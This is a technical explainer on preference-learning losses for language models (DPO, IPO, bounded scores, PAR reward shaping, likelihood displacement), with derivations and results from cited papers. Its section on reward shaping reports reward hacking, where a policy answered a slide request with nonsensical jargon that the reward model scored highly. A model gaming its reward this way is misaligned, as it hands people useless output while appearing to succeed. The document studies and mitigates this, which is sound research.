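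| Gap | Weight ÷ β, with β = 1 | Weight ÷ β, with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.998 | 0.646 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 4.6 | 0.010 | 0.387 |
| 20 | 0.000000002 | 0.119 |
| 46 | about 10⁻²⁰ | 0.010 |

A small β therefore makes training less selective. The example pair, with its gap of −6, gets only slightly more weight than a tie, and pairs that the score already orders correctly by a wide margin still get substantial weight.

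### Labels that all point one way

Suppose several annotators compare the same two responses and a share q of them prefer the first. The average loss is lowest when

β·gap = log( q / (1 − q) )

If four out of five people prefer the first response, the best value of β·gap is log 4 ≈ 1.386. If all five do, there is no best value, because a larger gap always gives a lower loss. Wills and colleagues state the general result that the preference log-odds minimise the expected loss and are infinite when the preference is certain.

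When a pair has only one label, as most do, q is 1 however close the judges' true preference is to 0.5. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland et al., 2024) gives the example of a true preference of 0.8 that looks like 1 in a small sample. At that preference, three independent labels would all agree 52% of the time. Conflicting labels on similar pairs can still limit the score gaps, because a language model shares parameters between responses, but a large enough model may be able to fit each pair separately.

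A penalty for moving away from the reference model doesn't help here. With a penalty weight of τ instead of 1, the factor e^s in the best policy becomes e^(s/τ), so a gap in true score multiplies the reference model's odds by e^(gap/τ).

| True preference | Odds multiplied by, with τ = 1 | Odds multiplied by, with τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 1.15 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 1.58 |
| 1 | Infinity | Infinity |

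When the preference is 1, the best policy never produces the losing response, whatever the value of τ. DPO has the same problem because it builds the penalty into its score, where τ appears as β. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) shows that the policies that minimise the DPO loss don't depend on the reference model when each pair has only one label.

Real training runs don't reach an infinite gap. Under plain gradient descent with β = 0.1, each extra 23 nats multiplies the number of steps needed by roughly ten, if the score gradients stay about the same size. Adam, a common optimiser, rescales small gradients and can move faster. Hu and colleagues say that early stopping, weight decay and limited model capacity keep the policy near the reference model in practice. These constraints also weaken DPO's theoretical justification, which assumes that the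 policy can take any form. In their simulation with three responses, the solutions from DPO and from reinforcement learning with the true reward moved apart as weight decay increased.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model avoids some of this problem because it fits the labels imperfectly. Its rewards stay finite, so the penalty still has an effect. DPO lacks this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

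### Identity Preference Optimization

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) changes what the policy maximises. The general objective is a function Ψ of the preference probability q, averaged over responses, minus τ times the divergence from the reference model. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, setting Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)) gives the same best policy as DPO. This function is unbounded and rewards tiny improvements near certainty, so raising a preference from 0.99 to 0.9933 gains as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.6. IPO uses Ψ(q) = q, which can't exceed 1.

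Let h be the gap in log-ratio scores between two responses, which measures how far the policy has shifted their odds from the reference model's. For the best IPO policy, h equals the difference between the two responses' average win probabilities, divided by τ. Suppose there are only two responses, the reference model produces them equally often, and the first always beats the second. Against an opponent drawn from the same reference model, the first has an average win probability of 3/4, counting a tie with itself as half a win, and the second has 1/4. The difference is 1/2, so h = 1/(2τ). The policy then chooses the first response with probability σ(h), which is 0.622 for τ = 1 and 0.993 for τ = 0.1.

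The training loss needs only the labels. Each labelled pair enters twice, once in each order, with a target of 1/τ for the winner over the loser and a target of 0 for the loser over the winner. Averaging the two squared errors gives, up to a constant,

IPO loss = ( h − 1/(2τ) )²

The next table compares the gaps that minimise the two losses when annotators label the same pair repeatedly.

| Share preferring the first response | Best β·gap, Bradley-Terry loss | Best τ·h, IPO loss |
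|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.405 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 1.386 | 0.3 |
| 0.99 | 4.595 | 0.49 |
| 1 | Infinity | 0.5 |

With a single label per pair, every pair falls in the last row of the table. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticises IPO for this uniform target, which pushes hard on pairs with a small true gap and holds back pairs with a large one. A target of 0.5 corresponds to a Bradley-Terry preference of 0.622, so a pair with a true preference of 0.55 would overshoot and one at 0.95 would fall well short. Repeated or conflicting labels reduce the problem, as the table shows.

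Uniform targets can also conflict with each other. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues ran an experiment with three responses and three labels: A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C. DPO gave all the probability to A for every value of τ, whereas IPO stayed near the uniform reference policy when τ was large. IPO's target for each score gap is 0.5/τ, but no scores can meet all three targets, because the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two. IPO minimizes the squared error, so its solution has gaps of 0.33/τ for A–B and B–C, and 0.67/τ for A–C. With τ = 1, the policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23, and with τ = 0.1 it gives A a probability of 0.96.

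The paper also reports a four-response case in which DPO favours a response that beats one rival with probability 0.99 but loses to each of the other two with probability 0.75. IPO favours a response that beats every rival with probability 0.75. The DPO result is puzzling because, when all pairs are equally common, the exact minimum of the Bradley-Terry loss ranks responses by average win rate, which would also favour IPO's choice (0.75 against 0.50). It may depend on how the experiment sampled pairs or how close the optimiser got to the minimum. All of the paper's experiments are small problems of this kind, without a language model, so they illustrate the mathematics better than they predict the quality of a trained chatbot.

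A finite target can also leave the policy preferring the rejected response if the reference model strongly favours it. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that IPO's target has to be large enough to overcome the reference model's preference. In the example pair, the reference model's log-probabilities are −20 for the chosen response and −11 for the rejected one, a gap of −9. With τ = 0.1, IPO adds 5 to this gap, so at zero loss the policy's gap is −4 and the rejected response is still 55 times as probable as the chosen one. For the chosen response to be more probable at zero loss, τ would have to be below 0.056.

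The target also doesn't fix either response's probability. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO controls the ratio between the two responses' probabilities but doesn't keep either one near its reference value. Lowering both log-probabilities by 10 leaves the IPO loss unchanged.

Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) object to both DPO and IPO in *Explicit Preference Optimization*. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model and h is zero, but changing h can almost always lower either loss. Training therefore changes the policy even on prompts where the reference model was already ideal. They prove, under mild assumptions, that no loss in a broad family containing both can improve the policy on prompts where the reference model does poorly while keeping it ideal on prompts where the reference model is already ideal.

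IPO also has a finite target for h but no limit on its gradient. In the published form, which multiplies the loss by τ, the derivative with respect to h is 2τh − 1. With τ = 0.1, this is −1 at h = 0, zero at the target of 5, and −5 at h = −20, and its magnitude keeps growing for pairs further in the wrong direction. The Bradley-Terry loss has an infinite target, but its gradient weight never exceeds β. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) recommends IPO because its preferences are bounded and DPO's implicit reward is not. This describes the objectives fairly but doesn't establish which one produces smaller gradients.

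### Whether unbounded scores make gradients explode

Arguments for bounded scores often start from the derivative of log π with respect to π, which is 1/π. The derivative is 2 at a probability of 0.5 and 20 at 0.05, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ASFT*, use these derivatives to criticise the Bradley-Terry loss. If the chosen response has probability π₁ and the rejected response has probability π₂, then with score log π

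derivative with respect to π₁ = −β π₂^β / ( π₁ (π₁^β + π₂^β) )

derivative with respect to π₂ = β π₂^(β−1) / ( π₁^β + π₂^β )

Ignoring sign, the loss's derivative with respect to the rejected response's probability, π₂, is π₁/π₂ times its derivative with respect to the chosen response's probability, π₁. If π₁ is 0.5 and π₂ is 0.05, the derivative for the rejected response is 10 times as large. Wang and colleagues conclude that the loss lowers the rejected response's probability faster than it raises the chosen one's.

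The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends on which response is more probable. In the example pair, the rejected response is about 400 times as probable as the chosen one, so the derivative on the chosen response is about 400 times as large as the derivative on the rejected one. The derivatives also don't always grow without bound. With β = 1, π₁ = 0.5 and π₂ approaching zero, the derivative on the rejected response approaches 2, because the weight shrinks as fast as 1/π₂ grows. With β = 0.1, the weight shrinks too slowly to offset 1/π₂, and the derivative is about 21,000 at π₂ = 10⁻⁶.

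A larger problem is that training doesn't adjust probabilities directly. At each position, a language model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + …)

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, write the policy in this form, as a product of softmaxes with one for each token in the response. Differentiating p_k with respect to its own logit gives p_k(1 − p_k). Multiplying by 1/p_k, the derivative of the logarithm, cancels the dangerous factor:

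derivative of log p_k with respect to z_k = 1 − p_k

derivative of log p_k with respect to another logit z_j = −p_j

| Token probability | Derivative of log p by probability | Derivative of log p by its logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.95 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 0.999999 |

The ratio between the entries for 0.05 and 0.5 falls from 10 to 1.9, and no entry in the last column can exceed 1. The gradient with respect to all the logits at one position has length at most √2. Over the example pair's 30 tokens, these lengths add up to at most about 42, and the weight reduces this bound to about 4.2 when β = 0.1.

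This bound covers only the gradient at the logits, which can grow as it passes through the rest of the network. The same is true in pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, which both minimise −log π. That loss is also unbounded, and its derivative has the same magnitude, 1/π, yet developers routinely train large models with it. An unbounded score alone therefore can't explain why preference training becomes unstable.

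The logit derivatives suggest a different cause. As a token in the chosen response approaches probability 1, its derivative 1 − p goes to zero and the upward push fades. For a token in the rejected response, the derivative goes to 1 as the probability approaches 0, so only the weight can reduce the downward push, and with β = 0.1 the weight remains substantial over tens of nats. Many steps in one direction can therefore move the policy a long way, even if each step is ordinary in size. Gradient clipping wouldn't prevent this, because it only shortens unusually large steps.

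Long responses can also make this worse, because the gradient of log π is a sum over tokens and so can produce larger updates. Shared parameters add to the problem, since lowering the probability of the rejected response can also lower that of the chosen one.

A bounded score changes how strongly training adjusts the probabilities of improbable tokens. If the score were a token's probability p, its derivative with respect to the logit would be p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 at p = 0.05 and about 0.000001 at p = 0.000001. Training would almost stop lowering the probability of a rejected token that is already improbable, but it would also almost stop raising that of a chosen token that starts out improbable, even though that pair may most need correcting.

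With one-sided labels, bounding the score also leaves the optimum at the edge of the score's range. The loss keeps falling until the chosen token has probability 1 and the rejected token has probability 0. The score gap is then 1, but the logits would have to be infinitely far apart. Bounding only slows the approach to the edge. To put the optimum inside the range, a developer needs conflicting labels or a loss with a finite target.

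### What a bounded score costs

Let R be the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores. The gap between two scores can't exceed R, so the preference probability can't exceed σ(βR) and the loss on a pair can't fall below log(1 + e^(−βR)). R is 1 for scores that range from 0 to 1, and 2 for scores that range from −1 to 1.

With R = 1 and β = 1, the highest possible preference probability is 0.731 and the lowest possible loss is 0.313. Even if every judge prefers the chosen response and the policy gives it the best possible score, the model predicts that more than a quarter of judges will disagree. To allow a preference probability of 0.99, βR has to be at least 4.6.

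| β, with R = 1 | Highest preference probability | Lowest loss | Largest weight ÷ smallest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.644 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 7.4 |
| 4.6 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 99 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 22,026 |

The last column gives e^(βR), the ratio of the weight on a pair that the score gets completely wrong to the weight on a pair that it gets completely right. If a developer switches from log π to a score between 0 and 1 and leaves β at 0.1, the two weights are nearly equal, so the loss puts little extra weight on mistakes. Multiplying β by 46 restores a cap of 0.99, but it also raises the weight at a gap of zero from 0.05 to 2.3, so the learning rate may need to change too.

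The cap can leave the ordering intact, since a predicted preference of 0.731 still ranks the right response first, but it makes the probabilities less accurate. If judges prefer a response with probability 0.95 and the model can predict at most 0.731, the average loss on that pair is at least 0.363, compared with 0.199 for a prediction of 0.95.

The cap is tighter than it first appears because all the responses to a prompt have to share the range. Suppose there are five responses, and each should beat the next with probability 0.8. Then β times the score gap between each response and the next must be 1.386, so fitting all four gaps requires βR = 5.55. With βR = 1 and equal gaps, each response can beat the next with a probability of only 0.562.

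A developer can set a rough bound by estimating the most one-sided preference between any two responses to a prompt and making βR at least as large as its log-odds. If 5% of labels are wrong at random, no label probability can exceed 0.95, so βR = 2.94 is enough to represent any of them. A smaller value makes the model understate some preferences. With a much larger value, the bound has little effect on the preference probabilities, although the flattening of the score near its edges still affects the gradient.

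Bounded scores are also useful for theoretical analysis, regardless of these practical trade-offs. Wills and colleagues clip the scores to a fixed interval when they bound the error from training on a finite dataset. Their wider analysis assumes that the true log-odds are finite, which rules out preference probabilities of exactly 0 or 1.

### Bounding the reward in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning offers another place for a bound. The reward model can keep its unbounded score, trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, while a later transformation limits the reward that the policy receives. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose such a transformation, called Preference as Reward (PAR):

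reward = σ( r − r_ref )

Here r is the reward model's score for the policy's response and r_ref is its score for a response from the reference model to the same prompt. The reward is the Bradley-Terry probability that the policy's response beats the reference response. With several reference responses, PAR averages these probabilities. PAR keeps the order of responses to a prompt but compresses high scores. Responses that score 2, 4 and 8 points above the reference get rewards of 0.881, 0.982 and 0.9997.

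The method is meant to reduce reward hacking, in which the policy finds responses that the reward model scores highly but that people wouldn't prefer. One policy trained without PAR answered a request for presentation slides with nonsensical aerospace jargon. Fu and colleagues found that the reward model's preference probability tracked an outside judge's win rate up to about 0.8, but less closely beyond that. Extra reward far above the reference is therefore poor evidence of quality, and σ increases little in response to it. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so centred scores are near zero, where σ is steepest and learning is fastest.

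The other reason is that very large rewards can disrupt the critic, a second network that predicts future reward in Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The critic is vulnerable because it learns by minimising squared errors. Fu and colleagues prove that if the reward at each token stays below 1 in size, the variance of the total discounted reward is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. Their experiments use γ = 0.999, which makes the bound one million, too loose to be very informative. PAR's reward arrives once, at the end of the response, and lies between 0 and 1, so its variance can't exceed 0.25. The penalty for leaving the reference model adds to this.

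The main experiment trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on about 33,000 UltraFeedback examples and compared PAR with the unshaped reward and seven other remedies. Three of the seven changed the reward model: WARM averages the weights of several reward models, ODIN separates quality from length, and Reg adds a penalty during reward-model training. The other four transformed the reward. The table gives results after one pass through the data. The win rate is length-controlled, as in AlpacaEval 2, but with the supervised fine-tuned model as baseline and DeepSeek-V3 as judge. MT-Bench is a two-turn conversation test scored from 0 to 10.

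| Method | Win rate | Average length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Unshaped reward | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| WARM | 60.7% | 1,073 | 4.73 |
| ODIN | 0.0% | 3,672 | 1.36 |
| Reg | 0.0% | 1,868 | 1.45 |
| Standardised by running mean and deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 | 1.51 |
| Clipped to one deviation from the mean | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
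| Log-sigmoid of centred reward | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

PAR did best, but the table doesn't show that bounding the reward is enough, because clipping also restricts the reward to an interval and it failed completely. Clipping's limits follow the running mean, so they can rise with the policy's rewards, and rewards within them keep their original scale. Min-max rescaling also has moving limits, but it compresses the rewards into an interval of length 1, and it came within four points of PAR. In a separate test, a fixed ceiling of 5 on the raw reward reduced reward hacking, as did raising the penalty for moving away from the reference model from 0.01 to 0.1.

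During a second pass through the training data, win rates stayed high for PAR but fell for its closest competitors, min-max rescaling and WARM. PAR worked about as well with one reference response as with ten.

The bound barely restricts the policy that PPO would eventually reach. With the main experiment's penalty weight of 0.005, a reward difference of 1 means the optimal policy could still multiply the reference model's odds by up to e^(1/0.005), or e²⁰⁰. PAR's advantage must come mostly from how training proceeds before PPO reaches that policy. This fits the paper's assessment that PAR has a limited effect on the best checkpoint's win rate and mainly gives developers more time to stop training.

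Fu and colleagues also tested other models and algorithms, which extends their result but doesn't independently replicate it. They used Anthropic's helpfulness data, with GPT-5-nano as the judge. With PPO and the unshaped reward, Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero and Llama-3.1-8B's also collapsed, while PAR kept both stable. Qwen3-4B didn't collapse under either reward. To check the judge, two of the researchers rated 200 comparisons themselves. They agreed with GPT-5-nano on about 75% of them and with each other on 78%.

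The effect was smaller with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has no critic. On Llama-3.1-8B, PAR finished with a win rate of about 0.62, compared with 0.52 for the unshaped reward, but on Qwen3-4B the unshaped reward finished slightly ahead, at 0.84 compared with 0.81. This supports the idea that much of PAR's benefit comes from protecting the critic, although the Llama result suggests that some of it has another source.

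Direct training on preference pairs has no critic either, so the critic-based argument for bounding doesn't apply. In the same tests, DPO, whose score is unbounded, reached about 0.74 on Llama-3.1-8B, well above both GRPO runs. It also had the best final win rate in the A2C and GRPO comparisons on Gemma2-9B. Using PAR's output, which lies between 0 and 1, as the score in a second Bradley-Terry loss would also bring back the cap, limiting the preference probability to at most 0.731 when β = 1.

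## Scoring by the log-ratio to a reference model

DPO's score is log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so the score measures how much training has raised or lowered a response's log-probability. The formula comes from the penalised reward objective that PPO maximises.

### Deriving the score

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begin with a reward r(x, y). For each prompt, the policy should maximise

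average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

where the average runs over the policy's own responses. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is itself an average over those responses, of log(π/π_ref), so the objective becomes a single average:

average of [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

The earlier examples took the best policy to be the reference model reweighted by e^(r/β). Call this policy π*:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

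The constant Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1, so it is the sum of π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Substitute this into the objective. The reference terms cancel, leaving

β log Z(x) − β × KL(π, π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

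The equation for the reward now expresses it through the best policy. Nobody can compute Z(x), because it sums over every possible response, but it depends only on the prompt. It therefore cancels when we subtract one response's reward from another's:

r(x, y1) − r(x, y2) = β [ log( π*(y1|x) / π_ref(y1|x) ) − log( π*(y2|x) / π_ref(y2|x) ) ]

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the two responses' scores. Replacing the optimal policy π* with the policy being trained gives the DPO loss, −log σ(β·gap), where gap is the preferred response's log-ratio score minus the rejected response's. Training on this loss requires no new samples from the policy.

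In the earlier example, responses A, B and C had rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the reference model gave them equal probability. With β = 1, the best policy gave them probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so their log-ratios are 0.69, −0.31 and −1.31. Each log-ratio is the reward minus log Z, which is 1.31 here. Log Z cancels when one log-ratio is subtracted from another, so the gaps between A and B and between B and C are still 1.

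Rafailov and colleagues prove that if the reference model gives every response a positive probability, any reward can be turned into β times the log-ratio of some policy to the reference model by adding a constant for each prompt. Only one constant works for each prompt. The log-ratio score can therefore represent any preferences that fit the Bradley-Terry model, as long as the policy can take any form.

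### What the score ranks

Because the reference model is frozen, a response's score rises by one whenever its log π rises by one, so the score increases with likelihood, as it should. However, ranking different responses by score can give a different order than ranking them by likelihood.

| | log π | log π_ref | Log-ratio score | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | −16 | −20 | 4 | 20 |
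| Rejected response | −10 | −11 | 1 | 11 |

The gap in the example pair is 3. With β = 0.1, the preference probability is σ(0.3) = 0.574 and the loss is 0.554, so the score ranks the pair as the judge did. Yet the policy is still e⁶, or about 400, times as likely to produce the rejected response as the preferred one, down from e⁹, or about 8,100, under the reference model. The score measures only the change from the reference model, so every response scores zero at the start of training, however well or badly the reference model ranks them.

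The score has no lower limit. Its upper limit is −log π_ref(y|x), because log π can't exceed zero. A response that the reference model produces half the time can score at most 0.69. With β = 0.1, raising its probability to 1 would move the preference probability only from 0.5 to 0.517. A preference probability of 0.8 needs a score gap of 13.9, so the rejected response's score would have to fall by the other 13.2 nats, making that response more than 500,000 times less likely. The scores of long responses can rise much further, so this limit matters mainly for short answers.

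### Why subtract a reference

The main argument for the log-ratio is that it can be derived. If a developer wants to trade reward against divergence from the reference model and accepts the Bradley-Terry model, those two choices determine the score. Another formula would generally lead to a different policy.

The reference model also gives each response its own baseline. The chosen response in the example pair started 9 nats behind the rejected one, perhaps largely because it is twice as long. If the score were log π alone, the pair would count as wrong until training closed that gap. With the log-ratio, the pair counts as correct once the chosen response has gained more log-probability than the rejected one. Subtracting the reference log-probability also adjusts for rare names or unusual phrasing, which lower a response's probability without making it worse. But the reference model's probabilities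 also carry some information about quality, and the subtraction removes that too.

Rafailov and colleagues tested how well DPO optimises the penalised objective on film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward. Across 22 training runs with several methods, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO could use the classifier directly. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO's, and people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of comparisons. The film-review experiment is more informative here because it measured both terms of the objective. But the models had at most 6 billion parameters, and a different PPO implementation might have done better.

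### Likelihood order after training

A policy generates text from π, so a developer might expect training to make chosen responses more likely than rejected ones. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) measures this as ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy gives the chosen response at least as much probability as the rejected one. Reward accuracy compares the log-ratio scores instead, so the example pair counts as correct for reward accuracy but wrong for ranking accuracy.

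Open models trained with DPO or reinforcement learning scored below 60% on common preference datasets. On AlpacaFarm, one of these datasets, the DPO model Zephyr-7B scored 42%, or 54% when each log-probability was divided by the response's length. The researchers calculated the score that perfect optimisation would achieve, given the proportion of raters who preferred each response. Their median estimate for Zephyr, over a range of β values, was 99% without length normalisation and 98% with it.

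The actual figure is so much lower because the policy has to reverse the reference model's ranking on pairs the reference model gets wrong. Suppose the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response exceeds that for the chosen one by c. The policy ranks the pair correctly only once the log-ratio gap reaches c, so the loss on that pair must fall to log(1 + e^(−βc)).

| Rejected response's lead under π_ref | Loss needed for correct order, β = 0.1 |
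|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 |
| 9 (the example pair) | 0.341 |
| 20 | 0.127 |
| 50 | 0.007 |

The average loss can fall a lot while pairs like the last one stay in the wrong order. When the researchers trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs had been corrected by the time validation loss was lowest. Training had mostly widened the gaps on pairs that the reference model already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only after the model had begun to overfit.

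Low ranking accuracy doesn't prove that a model writes badly. Early in the Pythia run, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together, but as the model moved further from the reference model, win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. Test loss was still falling too, so it didn't reveal the drop in win rate. The paper doesn't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. A policy will rarely reproduce either response in a pair word for word, so ranking the two correctly matters less than how training changes the responses the policy generates.

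### When DPO matches reward-based training

Even the ideal policy can rank a pair in the wrong order. If the true reward difference is Δr, the derivation gives

log( π*(chosen) / π*(rejected) ) = log( π_ref(chosen) / π_ref(rejected) ) + Δr/β

For the example pair with β = 0.1, the right side is −9 + 10Δr. It is positive only if Δr exceeds 0.9, meaning that judges prefer the chosen response with probability above 0.711. At a true probability of 0.8, the ideal policy makes the chosen response about 130 times as likely as the rejected one. At 0.7, the rejected response is still 1.7 times as likely as the chosen one.

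Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that DPO matches reward-based training only when the right side is positive for every pair. Otherwise, they say, the reward-based optimum favours the rejected response while DPO still pushes towards the chosen one. They accept in an appendix that substituting the best policy into the Bradley-Terry formula is valid in either case.

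The condition is useful for checking whether the policy that both methods aim for, given accurate preferences, ranks a pair in the judge's order. It doesn't separate the pairs where the methods agree from those where they differ. If labels reflect the judges' true preference rates, the DPO loss is lowest at β·gap = Δr, which is also the reward-based optimum, whether or not that optimum ranks the chosen response first. If each pair has a single label, DPO's best gap is infinite, so the methods differ even on pairs that meet the condition.

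That order is often wrong. Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of pairs failed the condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts at β = 0.1. The reference model's log-probability differences had a standard deviation of 46.69 nats, while the correction Δr/β averaged only 0.20. That average implies a typical Δr of 0.02, or a preference probability of 0.505, so the rewards were probably not on the Bradley-Terry scale. If judges preferred every chosen response with probability 0.8, the correction would be 13.9 nats, and about a third of pairs would still fail, assuming the differences are normally distributed.

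The paper also describes a region where a policy has improved on the reference model but still gives the rejected response more probability. The example pair is in that region, at −6 compared with −9 under the reference model. Yang and colleagues argue that policies get stuck there because the gradient weakens as the two responses approach equal probability. How much it weakens depends on the starting point. For the example pair, the weight falls only from 0.5β to 0.29β at a tie, but for a pair that starts 50 nats behind, it falls to 0.007β.

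The paper that proposes Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO) tests the effect of a poor reference model by first fine-tuning Llama on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. It then trains the model on the remaining pairs with DPO and with CPO, which requires a larger gap before the loss on a pair becomes small.

| Share of data used to spoil the reference | Pairs failing the condition | DPO, length-controlled win rate | CPO, length-controlled win rate |
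|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.9% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 56.8% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

CPO's advantage was much smaller with the original reference model, at 26.6% against 25.1% for DPO on AlpacaEval 2. These figures came from a different judge, so they can't be compared with those in the table. The smaller advantage fits the claim that DPO depends on a good reference model. The reason CPO helps is less clear. Its extra margin is γ times the sum of 1/π_ref for the two responses. With the paper's γ of 0.25 and whole-response probabilities, the margin for the example pair would be about 120 million, and every pair would get the full weight of β. Either the experiments use probabilities on another scale, or CPO works by removing the weighting.

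### Why both likelihoods can fall

In practice, both responses often become less likely as the gap between their scores grows. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports large falls in the likelihood of both chosen and rejected responses after DPO, on test data as well as training data.

Some of this decline is unavoidable because the log-ratio, averaged over new responses from the reference model, equals −KL(π_ref, π), which can't be positive. In the example with A, B and C, the average is −0.31. If both responses in each pair come from the reference model, as in the original DPO recipe, their average score on new prompts has to fall as the policy moves away from that model. The chosen response's score can still rise, as A's did, so the identity doesn't explain why it so often falls too.

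Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the average log-probability of chosen responses. It can be harmless if the probability moves to equally good responses. To see where the probability goes, they trained models on a single prompt with one-token answers. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs, each with a different prompt.

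| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Sure" variants, but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | A "No" variant, but also "Yes" |

The first case is harmless, but the others move probability to the opposite answer. Similar displacement appeared without supervised fine-tuning and with IPO in place of DPO. Earlier explanations attributed displacement to limited model capacity, multiple training examples or long responses, but it also occurred in a one-prompt, one-token experiment, so none of these is necessary.

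Razin and colleagues attribute this to similarity between the two responses. A language model computes each token's logit as the dot product of the token's vector and a hidden vector that represents the context. Suppose the vectors for "No" and "Never" differ in only one coordinate, which is −1 for "No", −1.5 for "Never" and 1 for "Yes". A gradient step that favours "No" over "Never" raises that coordinate of the hidden vector. If the token vectors are held fixed, a rise of 0.5 changes the logits as follows.

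| Token | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | −0.50 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Never (rejected) | −0.75 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Yes | +0.50 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

Training makes "No" more likely relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but it raises the probability of "Yes" the most. The two negative answers are so similar that the direction separating them points towards a different answer.

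Longer responses have a related problem with shared tokens. Tokens before the first difference contribute equally to both log-probabilities, so they cancel in the gap. After that point, the same words often recur in similar contexts, so lowering their probability in the rejected response tends to lower it in the chosen one. Razin and colleagues measure the similarity by summing each response's hidden vectors. Their score is the inner product of the two sums minus the squared norm of the chosen response's sum, and a higher score predicts more displacement.

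Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts instead lowered its refusal rate on a safety benchmark from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with the highest similarity scores prevented the drop, and worked better than adding a supervised loss on chosen responses. This result supports the similarity explanation more strongly than the correlation alone does.

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, instead point to the weight on the rejected response. The loss approaches zero as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, even if the chosen response's probability is low, as long as it doesn't also approach zero. In their example, the reference model gives the chosen response 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1, with β = 0.1. Raising the chosen response to 0.9 and keeping the rejected one at 0.1 gives a loss of 0.653. Lowering the chosen response to 0.2 and the rejected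 one to 0.0001 gives a lower loss, 0.430, even though 80% of the policy's probability is now outside the pair.

This shows that the loss allows the chosen response's probability to fall, but similarity better explains why it falls in training. Cho and colleagues also blame the 1/π factor in the derivative for rejected responses, although the softmax cancels it. They propose limiting the rejected response's effect. They are sceptical of adding a supervised loss because, with β = 0.1 and a weight of 1, it pushes up the chosen response's log-probability at least ten times as strongly as DPO does.

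### The two roles of β

Lowering β enlarges Δr/β, the ideal policy's correction to the reference model's order. At β = 0.01, the ideal policy would rank the example pair correctly if judges preferred the chosen response with a probability of only 0.523. But in practice, lowering β may produce a trained policy that is closer to the reference model.

In the derivation, β sets how many nats of log-ratio correspond to a given preference. Fitting a preference of 0.8 takes 13.9 nats at β = 0.1 and 139 nats at β = 0.01. But β also multiplies the gradient, so under plain gradient descent, dividing β by ten divides the first step by ten unless the developer raises the learning rate.

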